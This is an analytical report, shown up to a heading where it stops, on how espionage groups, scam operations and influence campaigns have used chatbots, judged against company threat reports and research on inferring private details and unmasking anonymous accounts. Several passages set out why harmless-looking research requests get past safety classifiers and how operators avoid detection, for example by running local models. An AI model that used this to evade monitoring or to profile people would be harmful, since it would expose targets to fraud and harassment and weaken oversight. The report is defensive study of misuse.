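The users also had ChatGPT draft emails in English to state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The drafts offered well-paid consulting work, flattered the recipients and were vague about the work. Every draft proposed moving the conversation to a video call. One user, who claimed to be a novice programmer, asked how to install face-swapping software for live video. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used it on a call, but it would have suited someone posing as an employee of a nonexistent firm.

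The research and the emails do not match closely. OpenAI describes research on Voice of America hosts but no email to any of them. In the one case where it connects a specific person with a specific draft, the user had done the reconnaissance himself. He had already found the person, an American in Shanghai, and he uploaded screenshots of the American's LinkedIn profile and had ChatGPT work the details into an email.

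OpenAI could not determine whether the users had sent the emails, and it found no evidence in the accounts that any target had replied. It acknowledges that some of the requests looked like plausible recruitment or ordinary software installation, but concludes that the fake company and the interest in geopolitics indicate a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment".

Whether the users sent the emails affects how to classify the case. If they did, ChatGPT's words reached the victims, and the case goes beyond reconnaissance. If they sent nothing, ChatGPT only helped prepare for an attack that never took place. Reconnaissance-only use would require the users to have thrown the drafts away and approached people in their own words, which is possible, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it.

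Evidence from outside OpenAI makes it more likely that the users meant to send something. NCSC (2025), a warning from the US government's counterintelligence centre, describes how foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, pose as consulting firms and headhunters to recruit current and former officials. The Justice Department has disabled 13 websites of fake consulting companies, which conspirators began creating in November 2023, according to an affidavit. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, describes Nimbus Hub itself as part of a persistent pattern of Chinese intelligence work against Western officials.

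Spies were using this approach before ChatGPT was released. In 2018, a Singaporean named Jun Wei Yeo set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs on LinkedIn and similar sites (FDD, 2025). He collected more than 400 CVs, over 90% of them from military and government officials with security clearances, and passed them to Chinese intelligence. A US court sent him to prison in 2020.

The history is some evidence of intent, because people who set up a fake consulting firm and write invitations in its name probably mean to send them. But it doesn't show whether they sent these particular emails. To know that, OpenAI would have needed access to the users' email accounts or a report from a recipient. With UNC6418, Google could presumably see more of what happened outside the chat.

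### How the companies noticed

In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes groups that used Gemini for coding and writes that "these activities triggered Gemini's safety responses". This seems to count against the argument that safeguards on single answers have little to catch. Google says it also took broader action against the groups' campaigns because of their "operational security failures", meaning mistakes in keeping their operations hidden.

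If the sentence covers the research on targets, then at least some of that research triggered Gemini's safeguards. But the sentence comes at the end of a part about code and attack tools, and the example given there is about those. UNC795, a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week, triggered safety systems when it tried to create things that Google's policies forbid, and Gemini did not comply. Google reports nothing like this in its entries on the four groups that researched targets. APT31's security testing is in the part on coding, so the sentence probably covers some reconnaissance, but of a technical kind in which the request includes ways of attacking a system.

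Google doesn't define a "safety response" either. It might be a refusal, or an alert that reached an investigator after Gemini had answered. Among the research requests, UNC6418's search for login details seems the most likely to have triggered one. UNC2970's questions about salaries seem the least likely, but they are the ones that matter for the argument. On balance, Google's sentence shows that attackers who do their research with AI often ask for other things that safeguards can recognise, but not that safeguards can recognise the research itself.

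Google says it has used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini, so that Gemini can refuse to help with such attacks. This should work for requests like UNC795's but do little about questions on jobs and salaries.

The operators' mistakes are stronger counter-evidence, because they show that a company can sometimes stop people whose requests look harmless. Google doesn't say what the mistakes were, but a mistake in hiding an operation is different from a suspicious question, and a more careful group might not make it.

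In each case where a company discloses enough to judge, evidence other than the AI-assisted research could have exposed the attackers. UNC6418 ran a phishing campaign, and Google already knew UNC2970 and APT42 as hackers. The users behind Silver Lining Playbook drafted their invitations in ChatGPT. Without those drafts, OpenAI would have known mainly that the users spoke Chinese, hid their location and took an interest in American officials. Many people in China use software that hides their location merely to reach foreign websites.

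The published cases are therefore a biased sample. They come from groups that were already known, were careless or used AI for more than research. Newcomers who asked a few ordinary questions and then attacked from elsewhere would probably not be among them, even if there were many.

### What outsiders can check

Only Google has the chat records, so nobody outside the company can confirm what UNC6418 asked, what Gemini answered or how many accounts were involved. "Shortly after" could mean two days or two months, and a phishing email that arrives two days after a search is much easier to connect to it than one that arrives two months later.

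Outsiders can check more of the attack itself. With the February edition, Google gives registered users free technical traces of the activity it describes, which other security firms can compare with their own records. OpenAI published screenshots of the Nimbus Hub website and linked to archived copies from May 2025, so anyone can confirm that the supposed firm had a site. Neither company has released the conversations that would connect the research to the rest of the attack.

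Companies have decent reasons not to publish the requests, which would show other attackers what works and might identify the people the attackers had researched. But this leaves readers dependent on companies with interests of their own. Google sells both Gemini and security services, so it has a reason to publish alarming cases and a reason to play down Gemini's part in them. Its finding on UNC6418 is somewhat more believable because it is unflattering. Few companies would invent a case in which an attacker asked their product for people's addresses and soon afterwards targeted those people with phishing.

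The Record notes that Google's findings mirror what several other AI companies have reported over the past two years. It would be surprising if they had all made the same mistake, so their agreement supports the general claim that hackers use AI to research targets. But each company reported on different users, so the agreement does little to link any one search to any one attack. Google also warns, in explaining its new names, that no two organisations see quite the same threats and that exact comparisons between the groups they track are rarely possible.

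Later evidence may be no easier to interpret. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who increasingly move from simple prompts to autonomous agents. Where an agent does both the research and the attack, the records of the two may be in one place. But for a group like UNC6418, which did its research in a chat and its phishing by email, someone still has to hold both sets of records and think to compare them.

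## What do cases from fraud show?

In fraud, the attackers often bring the two sets of records together themselves. A scammer who doesn't speak his victim's language pastes her messages and his replies into a chatbot to translate them, so the company that runs the chatbot can read both sides of the conversation. Published fraud cases are often more detailed than espionage cases for this reason. But they are poor examples of reconnaissance-only use, because the model wrote the translated replies that the victim receives.

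### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI introduced a three-step description of scams in June 2025 and has used it in later reports:

1. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message, a social media advert or a job offer from a stranger.
2. The zing stirs up emotion, perhaps attraction, greed or fear, which makes the victim easier to manipulate.
3. The sting extracts the money.

The June report applied these steps to "Wrong Number", an operation that probably ran from Cambodia and offered people high pay for trivial tasks. It promised more than $5 for one TikTok like, while some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. Recruits heard that their earnings were growing, then had to pay their own money to unlock larger rewards.

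The description starts at first contact, so it has no step for choosing the victim. Wrong Number apparently didn't have one either. It texted what looked like random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator, and dealt with whoever replied. Some scammers are more selective. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI recalls an operation that often approached American men in their forties in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI thinks that how scammers distribute their messages, whether at random or to chosen targets, matters a good deal to their success, however much AI they use.

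### Three operations from Cambodia

"Date Bait", which OpenAI describes in the February 2026 report, was a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating and escort service, then paid to run them on social media. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

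On Telegram, human operators worked alongside the automated system. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers then invented a fee to get one large final payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could.

ChatGPT also produced daily reports that listed each victim, his status, the staff assigned to him and the estimated value of his "kill". The scammers calculated these values themselves, and ChatGPT only put them into the reports. If it had decided how much to take from whom, that would have been close to targeting. The victims were also already talking to the scammers, so the estimates came too late to count as preparation for the attack.

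The figures for Date Bait are unreliable. OpenAI writes that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence is mainly what the scammers typed. Those messages suggest that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify these claims. The scammers may not have defrauded everyone they contacted, and staff who report to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when the sum is nearer $1,200.

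"False Witness", a scam described in the same report and also very likely run from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six fictitious law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and offered to recover the losses. They used ChatGPT to write promotional material, draft messages from the supposed lawyers and produce fake bar association cards, but most commonly to translate messages to and from victims on private messaging apps.

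When ChatGPT translated a victim's message for the scammer, only the scammer read the result, but the victim read its translations of the scammer's replies. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the translation went each way. In Wrong Number the two typically alternated, so a large part of the translation in False Witness probably never reached a victim either. Besides the scammers' own words, the evidence for False Witness includes public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms.

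OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes the most recent of the three operations. A network probably based in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. Some of the scammers prepared for fraud by researching material for dating profiles. This helped make their false identities convincing, but they learned nothing about a victim from it.

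| Operation | AI output that reached victims | AI output that stayed with the scammers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Adverts, chatbot receptionist, manipulative messages | Daily reports, help with accounts, translation between staff | Worked the Telegram chats, estimated each "kill", collected payments |
| False Witness | Promotional posts, lawyers' messages, forged cards | Translations of victims' messages | Corresponded with victims, collected fees |
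| Poipet network | Personas, chat messages, forged documents | Staff announcements, records of debts and fines, translation between staff | Dealt with victims on messaging apps, collected deposits |

In all three operations, ChatGPT wrote messages to victims as well as helping with work the victims did not see, so none of them used AI only for reconnaissance.

### Office work

Many of the scammers' requests would have looked ordinary in any office. The Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation". In Poipet, users drafted internal announcements and translated discussions about work permits. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a scam centre, almost certainly in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules, allocate desks and dormitory places,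 and manage its accounts.

A request for a staff rota looks harmless, so there is no reason for a filter to block it. Requests made for reconnaissance look harmless too, but that is the only resemblance, because a rota contains no information about victims. The cases therefore support the argument that filters miss much of the work behind a crime, but they aren't examples of AI used to find or study victims.

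Some of the office work looked suspicious. A few people in the Date Bait network told ChatGPT they were scam workers, and one user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Staff in Myanmar asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud. In Poipet, users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI treats these as signs of human trafficking, so some of the people running the scams may have been victims themselves.

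OpenAI says most of the scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were fairly simple tasks like translation, but this includes messages to victims as well as messages between staff. It doesn't publish the share of requests that were clerical.

### Rehearsing for a job

The best evidence of rehearsal comes from schemes in which people use false identities to get jobs, which OpenAI calls "deceptive employment". In schemes like Jasper Sleet's, the workers are North Korean, and their salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes.

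OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, first published in February 2025, describes dozens of accounts that fitted this pattern, though OpenAI couldn't determine who or where the users were. The users had ChatGPT tailor CVs to job adverts and invent referees for the applicants. After apparently getting hired, they had it write code, messages to colleagues and excuses for avoiding video calls.

The applicants also used ChatGPT to answer interview questions, apparently during the interviews themselves, so the employers would have heard its answers. In June 2025, OpenAI again reported help with "real-time interview questions". It also described a division of labour in which core operators tried to automate the writing of CVs, while likely contractors completed application tasks. OpenAI couldn't assess how often the schemes succeeded.

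Clearer evidence of practice comes from Anthropic (2025), which sorted the ways North Korean IT workers had used Claude:

| Type of work | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Building the systems behind websites and apps | 3% |

Interview preparation included writing answers as well as mock interviews and coaching, so rehearsal made up at most 10% of the activity, and probably less. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone already having the job.

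A mock interview is a good example of help that never reaches the victim, because the employer hears only what the applicant says later. Honest applicants also do mock interviews all the time. Anthropic found these accounts through public reporting and information shared privately by partners, and doesn't suggest that the practice interviews exposed anyone.

The scheme as a whole still isn't reconnaissance-only use, because the workers sent the employer AI-written CVs before the interview and AI-written code afterwards. AI did much of the work that a person was hired to do. Okta, which sells login security, likewise found in *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) that the workers used AI to keep several jobs at once.

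Anthropic goes further and describes the workers as completely dependent on AI, unable to write code or communicate professionally without it. This probably isn't true of North Korean IT workers in general. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) describes them as often highly skilled. Eleven governments issued the alert jointly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Anthropic sees only the workers who ask Claude for help, and the least skilled presumably ask for the most help.

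In 2026, people have been taking over some of the interviews too. The joint alert warns that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins to attend interviews and even meet employers in person, while doing the work themselves. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (홍, 2026), a Korean news story about an NBC investigation, cites the security firm Flare as finding that North Korean teams have recruited at least 14 Iranians as stand-ins since 2024, and that at least two got formal job offers from American companies. Some Iranians were offered $500 a month.

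The stand-ins seem to be a response to stricter checks. North Korean applicants had disguised themselves on video with AI filters, and some companies began asking applicants to make movements that can expose a filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un. But Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the investigations firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that was still using AI in interviews. When a stand-in attends the interview without using AI, AI's role is closer to preparation, although an AI-written CV would still count as material used on the employer.

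These schemes also involve some reconnaissance, since the applicants have to find employers. Fortune (2025) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found North Korean workers using AI to build tools for researching jobs and managing their applications. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical* reports that another security firm, Huntress, has since seen them expand their applications to jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing.

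### Who chose the victims?

Outside deceptive employment, few of the published fraud cases describe AI helping to choose victims, and the two that come closest are both incomplete.

In October 2025, OpenAI described an investment scam, very likely run from Nigeria, whose operators asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media adverts. A legitimate seller of luxury goods might well ask for the same targeting advice. ChatGPT didn't pick out any individuals. The advertising platform would have decided who saw the adverts, and the victims would have identified themselves by responding. The operators also had ChatGPT review their adverts, so its help went beyond choosing an audience.

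In the other case, reported by Anthropic, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers and to help build profiles of the victims from their browsing. This is much closer to targeting, and Anthropic thinks it would allow more sophisticated attacks later, but it doesn't report any fraud that followed. The forum member was also showing off the method to other criminals, so he had a reason to exaggerate its usefulness. Unlike a question about a finance director, the request involved stolen data, which gives a model grounds to refuse if it can recognise where the data came from.

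Police evidence on AI in victim selection is limited. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) says that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of possible victims before human operators take over. The chatbot screens people by talking to them, so it makes the first contact, which is already part of the attack. Europol's chapter on fraud names no such operation and gives no figure for how many there are.

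INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) mentions reconnaissance more directly. According to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, the assessment lists reconnaissance of potential victims among the tasks that AI agents can perform when they conduct an entire fraud. This claim is about what agents can do in frauds where AI also does the rest. We need experiments, such as those on phishing, to measure how much AI adds to the preparation alone.

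The evidence may be thin because many fraudsters don't need a chatbot to find victims. Europol describes criminal marketers who abuse large online platforms to supply fraudsters with huge numbers of victims. A scammer who can buy a list of people who clicked on an advert, or send thousands of texts and wait for replies, gains little by researching each person first.

Fraud against companies is different, because someone who poses as a supplier or chief executive has to know who approves payments. The hypothetical theft from the building firm is an example. Europol lists business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a business contact to obtain money, among the types of online fraud that EU countries report most often. It says AI has made such impersonation more realistic, but doesn't describe criminals using AI to research the companies.

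Another possible reason is that such frauds occur but do not appear in the reports, which have the same bias as the espionage cases. The scammers behind Date Bait and False Witness put their messages and business records into ChatGPT, whereas someone who used it only to choose a victim would give OpenAI almost nothing to investigate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out, but that estimate can include only the scams that OpenAI recognises.

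The same gap would hide anyone who stopped using commercial models. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that by 2026 threat actors would run AI models on their own machines, where companies like OpenAI couldn't see them. The prediction was too sweeping, since the Poipet network was still using ChatGPT in 2026, but OpenAI's reports can't show how many other groups have switched.

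## What do cases from influence operations show?

In two of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026, staff used ChatGPT to write reports for their managers. OpenAI therefore learned far more about their work than it would have learned from a scam centre's staff rota.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark". Much of the activity seemed meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of it to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. They hid their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and OpenAI has banned their accounts.

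The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) likewise reports that fake material was a minority of the work.

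The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. The operators' reports discussed pay scales, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably ran the centre and weren't just observing it or working for it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

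The centre's employees were real people who lived in Latin America, drew salaries and interviewed experts, and they apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Anyone looking for AI-written propaganda would have missed most of this work, because people wrote it in good faith.

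The operation's best-known trick targeted schools in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed the schools from a fake address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one such event at a school. After a Polish news report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country. Neither NPR nor Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT wrote the email, so the model may have had no part in the trick until the operators wrote it up for their superior.

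The operators did use ChatGPT in other deceptions. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they had it create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Johnson describes two fake recordings that the group spread. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial. If ChatGPT wrote those two scripts, its words reached the public and could have caused a panic during the protests.

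Dark Clark is therefore not a case of reconnaissance-only use. It wouldn't be one even without the forgeries, because a report to a superior about last month's emails comes after the harmful act and so isn't reconnaissance, targeting or rehearsal. The case is relevant because people did most of the deceiving themselves and mostly used the model for office work.

### How far did it reach?

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale published by the Brookings Institution. It measures how far an operation's message spreads, regardless of the tools the operators used. At step 1, the activity stays on one platform and shows no sign of spreading beyond the operation itself. At step 3, it has reached several communities on several platforms, and at step 4, mainstream media have picked it up.

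OpenAI rated Dark Clark at step 5, higher than it had rated any operation before. Most of the operations it tracks get a 1 or a 2. NPR links the rating to the Polish politician's public response, while Johnson points to the fact-checks and official denials.

The Peruvian event and the politician's reaction are on the public record, so the rating doesn't depend only on the operators' claims. It is harder to establish that the operators caused the event. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for things they had nothing to do with, and it warns that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". They also claimed as their work a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. According to Lautman, others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. OpenAI couldn't determine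 whether the operators belonged to Politology and were telling the truth or were boasting about somebody else's work.

A rating can also turn out to be too high. OpenAI (2025) had assigned step 3 to an earlier operation that used an AI newsreader, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

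### "Cyber special operations"

The other operation with extensive paperwork is Chinese. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked the model to help design and refine a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan already had six parts, which covered immigration, the cost of living and US tariffs, among other things.

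ChatGPT refused. The user came back at the end of the month with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report had five main topics, all from the original plan. Only the part about praising conditions in Inner Mongolia was missing.

The status report named a hashtag, so OpenAI could check whether the campaign was real. Its investigators found the hashtag in posts from late October onwards on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, next to memes that attacked Takaichi. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone saw them; the investigators found no YouTube video with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

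The refusal kept ChatGPT's advice out of the campaign, but it doesn't seem to have achieved much else. The user already had a plan and went ahead with most of it. Any delay lasted at most about two weeks, and nothing suggests that the user was waiting for ChatGPT's answer. The refusal also doesn't explain the campaign's tiny audience, since new accounts with no followers would probably have failed even with better advice.

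This request was also easy to refuse. The user named a politician and said the aim was to discredit her, whereas the man in the building firm's case gave no hint of his aim. The safeguard worked as intended, but people went ahead without the model's help. According to the user, the operation also had other AI models on its own machines.

### What the paperwork gave away

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user still had an account. If it had closed the account after the refused request, it would not have seen the status report, though the user would also have lost a convenient way to edit such reports. OpenAI doesn't say that it left the account open on purpose. A company in this position has to weigh what it may learn against the help it continues to give, and editing reports is fairly minor help.

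In this case it learned a lot. The user's reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched several of the claims to events outside the chat:

- The user described a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already found the site in 2024 and linked it to a Chinese influence operation.
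- The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 on mass-produced obituaries and pictures of gravestones.
- The user claimed that the operation had got X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo. The account was indeed restricted when OpenAI looked, though OpenAI couldn't confirm why.

Other claims are much harder to check, such as one that operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user also recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

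Operators had made the same mistake before. MTPR (2025) reports that the people behind the "Sneer Review" operation used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, and also had it write a performance review that described their work in detail. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, and that doing so helped get them caught.

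Editing a report is an ordinary task, but these reports described harassment and forgery, so an investigator who read one would know roughly what was going on. The two questions about a finance director contain no such evidence. The paperwork cases are therefore encouraging only for detecting attackers who write up their crimes on the same AI service they use for reconnaissance. A fraudster who works alone has no superior to report to and so may never write such a report.

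### Profiling critics

Influence operations come closest to reconnaissance when the operators collect information about their critics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The users in one group likely worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and for short insults aimed at his team's X account.

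ChatGPT refused to write the insults. OpenAI doesn't mention it refusing the request for information, and it is hard to see why it would have, since journalists look up Li too. The same people made both requests about the same man, but only the request for insults was recognisable as abuse. OpenAI doesn't report what the users did with any information they received.

The second group used terms typical of China's public security system. Its users asked ChatGPT for a concept for an AI system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", keep records and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. This resembles OpenAI's safe-completion approach. The advice probably made little difference, because a police force that can build such a system can find out how to store data.

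In an earlier case, from OpenAI's October 2025 report, Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system. The system would track the travel of people whom the entities categorised as high-risk and connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. When OpenAI recalled the case in June, it described only a request for help with a proposal.

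OpenAI's June report doesn't say that anyone built the system in either case. This omission is weak evidence that nobody did, because the authorities would run such a system on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see it.

The February case has the opposite gap, with good evidence of the harm and some evidence of the profiling, but only the user's word that AI did any of it. The critics named in the user's reports were certainly harassed. The user wrote that the teams analysed and profiled their targets and used AI systematically, including for profiling. The user also claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which OpenAI couldn't confirm.

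For critics inside China, the harmful act may be an arrest. The user described officers detaining and interrogating a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A model should refuse to help design a system for tracking a minority's travel, even if the authorities can build it without the model, because the consequences are so serious and such tracking has so few innocent uses.

### Most operations use AI to write

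OpenAI's reports of February, June, August and October 2026 together describe nine influence operations. In seven of them, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write or polish material for the public. The exceptions are Dark Clark and the "cyber special operations". The table gives the Breakout ratings of six of the seven, with Dark Clark for comparison.

| Operation | Origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout step |
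|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a website | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | Russia | Posts and batches of comments | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries | Articles, translations and comments | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors | 4 |
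| Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how influence operations in general use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its own cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. But the tally does show that an operation like Dark Clark is unusual among the known ones.

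OpenAI doubts that the AI-written text decides how well an operation does. Its best evidence comes from Fish Food, an operation linked to the pro-Russian Rybar network. A user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

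If views had risen in proportion to followers, the larger account would have got about 41,000. It got more than three times that, so something else mattered too, perhaps the wording or luck, though followers still explain most of the gap. The comparison is evidence that distribution matters a great deal. We can learn little from it about how much AI adds, because ChatGPT wrote all six tweets and a person might have written better or worse ones.

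OpenAI also draws on the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because an operation is rated 4 when it gets into mainstream media.

Text and distribution are harder to separate in Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark. Its operators invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT improve their long English articles and draft pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for them because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.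 If he is right, the operation got its distribution because of the AI-written text.

The evidence for this varies by outlet. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles and has since taken down the author pages. Daily Kos also carried some, but in a community section where anyone can post without review, so publication there is not evidence of the quality of the English. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, and OpenAI gave that part of the operation a rating of only 2.

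Leaving most of the work to people doesn't guarantee a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. None of the site's articles came from ChatGPT. The operators used it mainly to write posts promoting the articles, and those posts typically got few views. OpenAI found the fake institute by investigating the AI-generated posts, so it would have had much less reason to look if the operators had written them themselves.

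## How good is AI at scouting, and how much does that add to an attack?

The published cases show that attackers use AI to research people, but not what they would have managed without it. APT42, for example, might have found the same email addresses with a search engine. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other means available. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the two in an experiment, but investigators of real attacks mostly have no such comparison to make.

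Better scouting could help an attacker research each target with less effort, choose better targets, or approach them more convincingly. An experiment that shows one of these effects doesn't show the others, since a model can describe a person accurately without making that person more likely to pay the attacker.

### Guessing what people didn't say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. People often reveal such details by accident. When one writer complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 deduced that they came from Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

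GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%, from only 40 cases). Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55% after commercial software removed place names and similar details, which is still high for text that mentions no places.

GPT-4's answer counted as "right" if it matched the label the researchers had given the user after reading the comments, with the help of search engines in the hardest cases. They did not check these labels with the users. Because any disagreement counted as the model's mistake, the test could show that GPT-4 came close to a careful human reader but not that it was better than one. Its clear advantage was in speed and cost, with Staab and colleagues estimating that it was 240 times faster than people and 100 times cheaper.

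### Naming anonymous accounts

An attacker who knows that someone lives in Melbourne still has to find out who they are before phoning them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify the person behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

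People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 9 of 33 scientists, or 27%, and got two wrong. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the 27% is uncertain.

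A larger pool of candidates makes people only somewhat harder to identify. In a separate test, models matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. An older statistical method found almost none in the larger group. The amount people post makes more difference. When researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets, models correctly paired 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

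This ability matters most to attackers whose targets are hiding, such as the Chinese operators who went after critics of the Communist Party. Fraudsters seldom need it; the finance director's name, for example, was on her firm's website.

### Building a file on a named person

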